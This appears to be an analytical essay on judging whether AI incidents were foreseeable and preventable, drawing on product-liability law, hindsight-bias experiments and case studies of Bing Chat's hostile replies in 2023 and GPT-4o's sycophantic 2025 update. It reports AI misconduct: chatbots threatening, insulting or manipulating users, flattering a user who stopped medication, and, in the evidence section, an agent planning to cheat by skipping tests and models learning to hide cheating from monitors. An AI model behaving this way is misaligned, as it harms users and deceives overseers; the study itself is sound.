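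The objection has some force, because withholding a system is a real option. Popchanovska and colleagues found so many restrictive responses to incidents, including limits on systems and features, that they added a category to the catalogue. Many people who fear AI also mean withholding systems when they say that companies ignore known measures. But the same kind of argument also supports the opposite conclusion, that every incident is due to missing knowledge, because engineers who knew everything about a system could release it without the failure. Under either argument, every incident would get the same label, so the labels would be useless for comparing incidents.

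American courts have faced this problem with dangerous products, since a manufacturer can always prevent injuries by selling nothing. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, describes the traditional test, under which a design is defective if the manufacturer failed to adopt an alternative that would have significantly reduced the risk at an acceptable cost and without unduly sacrificing the product's usefulness. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend this requirement, which they helped write into an influential summary of American law. Under that summary, plaintiffs in most design cases must show that a reasonable alternative existed. For example, somebody injured while climbing out of a swimming pool could point to a safer ladder, but could not argue that the pool should never have been sold.

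The same comparison repairs the definition of a skipped practice. The investigator compares the released system with a feasible alternative that would have kept most of the benefit. Never releasing the system does not qualify, because it gives up all the benefit, but many milder restrictions do. Suppose 5% of the questions to the pharmacy's chatbot are about doses and all questions are equally valuable. A chatbot that refers those questions to a pharmacist keeps 95% of the benefit. If the pharmacy expects to use the new model for 100 weeks, delaying it two weeks for testing gives up 2% of the benefit. A developer that refuses to wait, to switch off one feature or to start with a small group of users may therefore have skipped a practice.

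Lawyers already argue about chatbots in these terms. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* reports that plaintiffs cite a chatbot that firmly refuses to produce self-harm content as a safer alternative design. An article in the National Law Review suggests that this analysis may not fit language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to particular programming. But engineers can measure the failure rate of a definite alternative, such as an earlier version of the model, a filter or a dose check, without explaining any single output, so the objection is weaker than it seems. It is more serious when the fault is something like a model's general tone, which no separate component controls.

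Under the repair, the investigator must still decide how much benefit counts as "most". The repair also gives an uncomfortable result when the failure is grave. Suppose a system is expected to bring benefits worth $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, and nobody knows how to build a safer version. The expected damage is $200 million, twice the benefit, so the developer should not release the system. Yet no alternative keeps most of the benefit, so by this test a developer that releases it has skipped no practice.

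Lawyers disagree about how to handle such cases. In 1995 the drafters of the American summary added an exception under which a "manifestly unreasonable design" could be defective even if no safer alternative existed. Toke wanted it removed, arguing that courts are not equipped to judge whole categories of products, such as cigarettes or handguns, and that the exception might apply so widely that the rule would have little effect. Courts had accepted such claims only three times, and legislatures had overridden the decision each time. This history is evidence of what courts and legislatures will accept, not of whether the products were worth the harm.

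Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it even if they took reasonable care, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the release was a mistake. American courts impose it on activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Shavell (2024) argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which a widely used chatbot would not meet.

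There are also good reasons to allow some dangerous products. A law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong cites the rabies vaccine, which can have severe side effects but protects against a disease that is almost always fatal. The seller must still warn people about the hazards. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, adds that respecting personal autonomy includes letting people buy dangerous products. That argument does not cover people who never chose the product, such as the owner of a computer system that someone else's AI agent breaks into.

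When a failure is grave and no safer alternative was available, it is best to record the cause as a known but unsolved problem and to judge the decision to release separately. Both sides of the argument about AI risk can then be partly right about the same incident, because the knowledge was missing and the developer released the system anyway.

### How a failure changes category

An incident with several causes, like the overdose, can carry more than one label. A single cause can also fit two categories. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to agree with its users, because users like agreement, but not know how to keep it from agreeing with dangerous ideas. That is both a deliberate choice and a known but unsolved problem. Ezell and colleagues allow similar overlaps in their scheme because they think categories should help people find corrections. Investigators should therefore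 say which cause each label belongs to. The labels don't measure how much each cause contributed, which has to be calculated separately.

Labels also change with time. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air in the first four months of 1954. Investigators could not explain the first crash, and they traced the cause to fatigue cracks starting at the corners of openings in the cabin only after the second. Before the first crash, this was an unknown failure mode. Between the crashes it was an unsolved problem, because people knew that a Comet could break up but not what to change. Once engineers understood the cracks, they could use rounder openings, and a manufacturer that kept the sharp corners would have skipped a known practice.

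An AI failure can go from unknown to solved within weeks, so two companies can have the same kind of incident in the same year and deserve different labels. A solved problem can also become unsolved again, because a measure that works on one model may fail on a more capable one. Hubinger expects this to happen with correction by people who read the model's output. A developer that relies on the old measure may not notice that it has stopped working.

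A failure becomes known to the whole field only if somebody publishes it. Gorovitz and MacIntyre observed that doctors rarely kept full records of their errors, presumably because they thought an error must show ignorance or ineptitude. They knew of only one profession that fully documented its successes and failures in public, British horse-racing correspondents. If an AI developer investigates an incident and keeps the result to itself, a repeat at the same company may count as a skipped practice, but the same failure at a rival is still an unknown failure mode.

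## What counts as evidence that a failure was foreseeable and preventable

All four labels depend on what people knew or could have done by the decision date, but investigators judge this after the incident, when they already know the outcome. They need to judge foreseeability and preventability separately. A failure was foreseeable if a competent developer with the information available at the time would have expected it. It was preventable if a measure available at the time would probably have stopped it at acceptable cost.

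A failure may be foreseeable but not preventable. Any company that offers a language model to a million customers can expect it to state some falsehoods, but nobody knows how to stop all of them. A general safeguard can also prevent a failure that nobody foresaw. If a rare symbol in a leaflet made a pharmacy's chatbot misread a dose, staff could not have expected it, but checking the answer against a dose table would still have blocked the error. The misreading is then an unknown failure mode, but the missing dose check can count as a skipped practice, because ordinary errors were reason enough to have one.

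### How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows its outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 in experiments with Israeli students, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). The students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read a false outcome.

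Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In all of them, students rated the reported outcome as more likely than those not told the outcome did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

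In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Judging what a developer should have expected is much the same task as the one in the third experiment.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. An investigator reading a company's old emails can make the same mistake, because the one email that mentions the failure now looks more important than it did when it arrived.

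FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but an experiment on legal blame found a large effect.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator in winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth the money if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard a trial held after the city had decided against hiring one, a loose barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had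 flooded a bakery's property. Six witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions, and both groups had to apply the 10% threshold.

Only 6 of the 25 people at the hearing (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) found that the city should have done so. The judge warned roughly half of the people at the trial about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not.

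The jurors in this study were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that a plaintiff has to prove the case. A trial may also invite blame more than a planning hearing does. The result doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly, because people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet, as Kamin and Rachlinski concede. The evidence in the recording tends to support the first group. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years (8.3%) and had never risen as high as the bridge, though debris might have dammed it at a lower level.

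A bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, but *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to use it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 releases come from careless developers and that 20% of these fail, while only 2% of the other 900 do. Then 20 failures follow careless work and 18 follow careful work. Learning that a release failed therefore raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to 53%, a large increase but far from proof. An investigator who makes this adjustment and then also interprets every old document in light of the failure is counting the outcome twice.

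Warning people about hindsight bias does not work, but Kamin and Rachlinski note that the studies that succeeded in reducing it made people write down reasons why events might have gone differently. An investigator can do this for an AI release by using documents dated before it to list the reasons to expect that nothing would go wrong. A stricter method would be to give outside engineers the files from several releases, without saying which one failed, and ask which they would have stopped. This would be hard to do with a famous incident because the engineers would recognise it.

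### Legal tests for what a developer should have done

AI investigators can use the legal distinction between actual knowledge, which is what a defendant knew, and constructive knowledge, which is what the defendant should have known. Without the second category, a company could protect itself by never looking for faults.

Constructive knowledge is hard to apply to a chatbot because the developer may have a record of nearly everything it has said. The logs may contain examples of a failure for weeks before it becomes news, without anyone having read them. The fairest test is whether ordinary monitoring would have found them. Suppose staff read a random sample of 10,000 conversations. They would almost certainly see a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, so the developer should have known about it. They would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 10 million,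 and the developer should not be treated as having known about it just because it was in the logs.

The best-known rule for deciding whether somebody should have taken a precaution comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when several broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for not taking a precaution if B is less than P × L.

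Hand also found that the attendant's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, because nobody would have listened if he had complained about the mooring lines. But if he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner therefore recovered the full cost of the collision but only two thirds of the cost of the sinking.

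Suppose an AI developer could test an update for another week, at a cost of $200,000 in staff time and delay. The update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would do $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $500,000. If the test would catch half of such faults, it removes $250,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, and the developer should run it. If the chance of a fall is only 0.5%, the test removes $125,000 and is not worth running, because the chance must be above 0.8% for the test to remove more expected harm than it costs.

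This calculation follows the usual modern economic approach of comparing the cost of the test with the harm it would remove. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test was somewhat different. Under either test, the verdict depends heavily on a probability that hindsight inflates. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling participants that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they assigned to it, on average. If an investigator's estimate shifted in the same way, a chance of 0.5% would look like nearly 1%, which would make a reasonable decision look negligent.

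Hand's formula is hard to apply to AI because a month-old model has no long record of failures, whereas harbour masters in 1944 had seen many barges break loose. Even Hand put no numbers into the formula. The probability used also has to be the probability for the whole release. A developer may truthfully say that only one conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong, but if its chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, ten conversations go badly wrong every day.

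### When no company takes the precaution

A developer may reply that none of its competitors used the missing measure either. American courts do not accept this as a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, but the tugs had no working receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable, although only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand, who wrote this opinion too, said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

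The facts supported this conclusion unusually well. An adequate receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and four other groups of barges had taken shelter that day, after a forecast milder than the one the two tugs missed. The master of one tug testified that he would have turned back if he had received the later forecast. The other master said the same, but the court gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning". AI cases often lack this kind of evidence about whether anybody would have acted on the missing information.

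The ruling is also narrower than people sometimes assume. The court wrote that some precautions are so necessary that they are required even if everybody omits them. But it did not have to rely on this, because there was no settled custom and one company had already installed radios. The closest match for AI is a safety test that one laboratory runs and others do not. The comparison is weaker if the test was new or worked only on the first laboratory's model, since a radio receives the same forecast on any boat. Competitors may also not know about the test, whereas a tug owner could easily find out about radios.

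### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the European Union's directive on defective products, a manufacturer that argues nobody could have discovered the defect has to prove it, so the defence fails if the evidence is evenly balanced. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, which fairly closely matches the definition of an unknown failure mode. It does not protect a developer that knew its chatbot would sometimes invent facts, even if nobody knew how to prevent this. A court could therefore hold a developer liable for a product whose failure was foreseeable but not preventable.

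The word "discover" is hard to apply to a language model. Most faults in a chatbot appear when somebody types the right question, and anyone could have typed it before release. If that made a fault discoverable, the defence would never succeed. A better test is whether known testing methods would have led a competent tester to the question.

The directive also makes it easier for injured people to win cases that they cannot fully prove. Its recitals cite machine learning as a kind of complexity that can make proof too difficult. When proof is too difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the manufacturer does not rebut it. Someone suing over an AI system therefore does not have to explain how it works inside. This may be a fair way to decide who pays, but an investigator can learn little about what the developer knew from a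 ruling that rests on such a presumption.

### A ladder of evidence

The six kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The first three date from before the incident, so hindsight cannot have affected their content, though it can still affect how people read them.

**Internal documents written before the incident** are the strongest evidence. They include test results, lists of accepted risks, and messages in which staff approved a release or objected to it. They can prove that the developer knew about the failure, and sometimes that it considered a remedy and rejected it because of the cost. For AI systems, they can also include the model's written reasoning during tests. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed it planning to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. A developer that has such a record before release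 has a dated description of the problem.

Even an internal warning does not prove that the decision was unreasonable. In the drawbridge experiment, every participant saw a memorandum from the city's own disaster commission that listed flooding among several hazards and recommended considering a winter operator. Three quarters of those who did not know about the flood still decided against hiring one. The investigator should therefore ask how many similar warnings the company received and how many proved correct. If staff raised 200 concerns about a release and three proved correct, the managers' task was harder than those three alone suggest.

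Both sides have reasons to present the documents selectively. A plaintiff's lawyer or a former employee will quote the most damaging messages, and the company will publish the most reassuring ones, if it publishes any. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also stop putting their worries in writing. Courts can partly correct for this by ordering disclosure. Under the European directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer hand over relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to, the court presumes the product was defective.

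A **dated warning from outside**, such as a message to the developer or a public post, can show that someone without inside information had described the failure. If the developer replied, the exchange can also prove that it knew of the risk. But a warning usually cannot prove that a remedy existed, or that it deserved more attention than other warnings that turned out to be wrong. People who warn about many dangers will be right about some, and they gain reputation when they are.

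The original text matters because people misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Participants later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Critics and former staff who sincerely recall warning a company may be wrong in the same way. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that suits eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026 cite whistleblowers as a sign that the company should have known about dangers in its products. That claim is much stronger if the whistleblowers wrote their concerns down at the time.

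**Published research on the same failure** can show that the field knew about it, even if the developer did not. It is often also the best evidence that the failure was preventable, because a paper may measure how much a remedy reduced it. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it may learn to hide the cheating instead. A developer that did this after the paper appeared could hardly claim the failure was unknown. But research on one model does not prove that another will fail in the same way, or that the same remedy will work on it. Researchers also benefit from striking results, and AI companies, which produce some of this research, can choose which findings to publish.

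**The developer's postmortem**, its written account of the incident, ranks below these because the company writes it afterwards, with its reputation and possibly a lawsuit in mind. It is often the only source for the order of events and the list of tests, because its writers have seen records that outsiders haven't. Statements that damage the company are the most believable, since it has little reason to invent them. Claims that nobody could have foreseen the failure need support from other sources. The company may also prefer to name a cause that sounds technical and already fixed, or to blame a single employee.

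The explanation of an incident may be only a guess. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was not obvious even to OpenAI. Hindsight also affects engineers writing a postmortem, who may blame themselves for missing a fault that was not visible at the time. Others can check whether a particular test was run, but a statement that the team should have known is a judgement.

**A fix that worked within days** shows that a remedy was feasible once the engineers knew what was wrong. If they used an existing method, such as reverting to the previous version, it also shows that they could have limited the harm as soon as they noticed it. It does not show that the failure was foreseeable. If a model could fail in 1,000 ways and each took a day to test for, checking them all before release would take 1,000 days of work. The engineers can write the right test in a day after the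 incident because they know which failure to test for.

American courts treat later fixes in a similar way. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, but may use it to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. In one case, a court let the jury hear that Boeing had redesigned a part after a crash, to show that a safer design was possible. The committee that drafted the rule quotes a nineteenth-century English judge, who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". But the committee's main reason was that companies might delay repairs if a repair counted as an admission of fault. An investigator outside court can use a later fix, but only as evidence of what was possible.

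Critics tend to overstate what a quick fix proves, because that makes the company look negligent. The company may overstate how well the fix worked, because it wants users back. To check the company's claim, somebody has to measure the failure rate before and after the change.

**Inference from outputs** is the weakest evidence. A genuine transcript or screenshot can show what a system did, and outsiders can estimate a failure rate by repeating the question many times. But the same output can have several causes, and the transcript doesn't show which one was responsible, which tests the developer ran, or which warnings the developer received. A user may also have tried 200 prompts and posted only the most alarming answer. The developer could check its logs for this, but it has an incentive to describe the answer as rare.

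If no internal warning has become public, that is only weak evidence that nobody at the company saw the danger. Companies rarely have to release such records outside a courtroom, so it is often at least as likely that a warning exists and nobody outside has seen it.

To attribute a failure to a skipped practice, an investigator usually needs one kind of evidence that somebody had described the failure by the decision date and another that a known measure reduced it. The case is strong if dated documents from before the decision support both points, and moderate if one point depends on the developer's own later account. It is weak if it rests only on a quick fix or on the outputs, even if the failure looks obvious now.

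## Warnings before release: Bing Chat in 2023

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its Bing search engine. It ran on technology from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot had insulted or threatened them.

In the best-known conversation, on 14 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose chatted with Bing Chat for two hours. As Mollman (2023) recounts in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, the chatbot told Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose admitted that he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the chat feature, which also appeared in the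 system prompt. When another user, who had published that prompt, asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it threatened him.

Microsoft gave its first explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first seven days of testing with people in more than 169 countries. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from the tone its designers intended. Microsoft suspected that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person typing. The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it.

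Ten days after the launch, Microsoft's second post titled *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, well past the point where Microsoft had seen trouble.

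### Microsoft's case that it could not have known

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the day after the conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president in charge of consumer marketing, argued more generally that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab, as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

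Microsoft also wrote in its first post that it "didn't fully envision" people chatting with the chatbot for entertainment and to learn about the world, a use it presented as a success. This admission doesn't mean that Microsoft had no idea the chatbot could turn hostile.

The unforeseen use still matters because it may explain what the testers missed. In an October 2023 account for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described many rounds of red-teaming before the preview. Some testers attacked the system, while others looked for problems by using it as ordinary people would. The account doesn't give the length of the testers' conversations. If the testers mostly asked a few questions at a time, as people do with a search engine, they could have worked carefully and still missed a failure that appears after 15 questions. This is the best argument that Microsoft lacked the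 knowledge it needed.

But Scott's claim is hard to accept literally. Roose had no special equipment. A tester asking one question a minute could finish a 15-question conversation in 15 minutes and 100 of them in 25 hours. Staff could have held longer conversations, even though they could not have guessed every subject that users would raise.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft had already tried the chatbot on the public. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023), Gupta wrote that it became rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta warned that its behaviour might be reported, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) quotes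 another reply from the thread, "I am perfect and superior." Semafor found that a second user had asked for the bot to be removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the problem and asked whether it was about Bing.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine. But Gupta posted them more than two months before the preview opened, so nobody could have copied the name or the style from the later news stories. The complaint also described the failure specifically enough that an engineer could have tested for it by comparing the chatbot to another robot, threatening to report it, and checking whether it insulted the user. The published quotations don't show how many questions came before the hostile replies, so they don't connect the hostility to long sessions.

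Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

A Bloomberg article in The Star, by contrast, reports that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. If so, engineers knew about them before the release. But in its statement in the article, Microsoft mentions only "insights" from earlier tests and continued tuning, and does not acknowledge that anyone had seen the complaints.

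Even on Parakhin's account, Microsoft should have known, because the complaint was on its own forum and came from a trial it was running to learn how people reacted. Semafor's writer thought executives could be forgiven for not reading the forum posts, but argued that they should have known chatbots go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after launch for posting racist and sexist messages. Tay is weaker evidence than the complaint, because it shows only that chatbots can misbehave in public, which Microsoft's testers already assumed.

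### Which model Microsoft tested in India

The complaint may have been less useful to Microsoft if the Indian chatbot ran on an older model than Bing Chat, because a fault in an old model may not appear in its successor. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.

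The question came up again because of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. In its account for the British summit, Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. If a model passes certain capability thresholds, staff document its risks and test results, and the board reviews it before it is first released or used in a product. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately.

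In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that this process had failed. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, he said he had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

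Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. At that stage, the only evidence for it was a second-hand account from one former employee, which the company denied.

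Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to the summary, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told his board that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz then investigated Altman for the New Yorker. Semafor covered their article on 6 April 2026 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes a passage in which an employee asks Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored".

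Microsoft confirmed after the article appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, the company contradicted Shaw's denial almost two years later. This is a single news report that does not quote the confirmation, so it is unclear whether Microsoft also conceded that it had lacked approval.

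Microsoft's statement from February 2023 could still be literally true, because the feature may have started on earlier models in 2020 and been running on GPT-4 two years later. Microsoft may also have been testing several models at once, so the confirmation doesn't prove that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. But it does make the complaint harder to dismiss as a problem with outdated technology.

The lack of approval probably did not cause the February incident. Kokotajlo himself said that the board's procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and Shaw said that the February release had been through a review. The unapproved test was useful because it produced a warning, but running it outside the normal process may have made that warning less likely to reach the people reviewing the later release.

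### Why the model behaved this way

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has publicly explained what in the model's training made it hostile. The two causes Microsoft gave in its blog post concern the conversation rather than the training. They are plausible, because the model continues the text of a session, and a quarrel is likely to continue once it has started. But ChatGPT also generates text this way, and Fortune (2023) observed that it was much better behaved.

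The main hypothesis is that Bing Chat had too little post-training, or the wrong kind. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent about six months on post-training before releasing it in March 2023. Some outside observers think Microsoft took an early version of the model and did its own post-training in less time. They point out that Bing Chat tended to repeat itself, as models with little post-training often do.

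A Wall Street Journal report from June 2023 fits this hypothesis. According to TheWrap's summary, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, OpenAI had told Microsoft early that year to slow down because putting an inadequately trained model into Bing could produce strange replies. Lokmat Times reported in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) that OpenAI had warned it might take time to minimise "the inaccurate and strange responses". Microsoft declined to comment.

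The report appeared four months after the incident, when OpenAI had reason to distance itself from Bing's problems, and the published summaries do not quote any document from before the release. The warning was also too general to base a test on. It is better evidence that Microsoft could have waited than that Microsoft knew what would go wrong.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis. A later magazine account, based mainly on Microsoft's side of the story, says that the model did go through reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft used the method less extensively or less well than OpenAI did.

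The model's size may also have contributed. Fortune cites earlier OpenAI research in which people often preferred answers from smaller models trained on better data to those from larger, more capable models. If so, a large model would need more careful post-training to be as pleasant, so both this explanation and the first could be true.

Rerunning the same long conversations on versions of the model with more and less post-training could help settle the question. Only the two companies could do this now, because Microsoft ended the last public access to the original model in August 2024.

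### Whether a turn limit was available

A turn limit needs only a counter and a command that clears the conversation, and Microsoft introduced it in ten days. It also inconveniences users little if most of them finish within 5 turns. The limit was therefore practical before the release, but it is less clear that anyone had a reason to use it. No public document from before 7 February links hostile replies to long sessions. When Scott spoke to Roose, he mentioned limiting the length of conversations only as something Microsoft might experiment with.

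Microsoft could probably have found the link in its own trial. If 1% of the Indian conversations ran to 25 turns or more, as in the February preview, a random sample of 500 would have contained about five of them, and the chance of it containing none would have been under 1%. Staff who read those five in full might have noticed the tone changing, though they could have missed it if only a few long conversations turned hostile.

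Nobody outside Microsoft knows how well the limit worked, because the company has not published the rate of hostile replies before and after. Microsoft also made other changes at about the same time, such as having the chatbot end conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, so any improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone. Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 turns, twice the length at which it had first reported trouble, which suggests that the other changes mattered. A limit might not have stopped the chatbot from threatening the user who had published its system prompt, since the threat came in reply to a simple question.

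By October 2023, Microsoft was listing limits on session length among its safety measures for Bing Chat, to reduce "conversational drift". Developers whose chatbots later failed in long conversations, as in some of the suicide-linked cases, could therefore have read about both the problem and a possible safeguard in published material.

### Classification

The incident was foreseeable by 7 February 2023 because the complaint from India had described the same behaviour, so the failure mode was not unknown. The behaviour was not a deliberate choice either, since nothing suggests that Microsoft wanted its search engine to insult users, even if it accepted some risk by releasing early. The incident had three causes, and the remaining labels differ for each.

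The model's tendency to become hostile is best classified as a **known but unsolved problem**, though the evidence is weak. Microsoft's red-teaming and other safeguards did not prevent it. If the company left out post-training that OpenAI was already using successfully on ChatGPT, this would instead be a skipped practice, but only the training records could show whether it did.

Moderate evidence suggests that the failure to follow up the complaints from India was a **skipped practice**. The forum thread shows that users had reported the behaviour, and Parakhin admitted that his team had missed cases. Reading feedback from a trial and trying to reproduce serious complaints is routine and takes little effort. The failure to do this is the best candidate for a root cause, because following up complaints would have caught other faults too. The evidence is not strong because engineers might not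 have reproduced the hostility, and managers might not have delayed the release even if they had.

The missing turn limit may also have been a skipped practice, but the evidence is weak. It is mainly that Microsoft added the limit quickly afterwards. An internal message from before the release that mentioned trouble in long sessions would make the case much stronger.

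## A known failure with no release test: the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025

Microsoft never published its test results for Bing Chat, so any account of that incident's causes relies heavily on inference. OpenAI disclosed much more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Within a week of starting to withdraw the update, it had described its checks and admitted releasing the model despite doubts among its own testers. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests.

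OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained immediately. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. CNN (2025) reported that when another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and gone on a spiritual journey, ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you."

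OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring the update and decided on Sunday 27 April to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and reported there that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison, an independent developer, called that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

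### How user feedback can reward flattery

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful in training because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish the weights of the signals.

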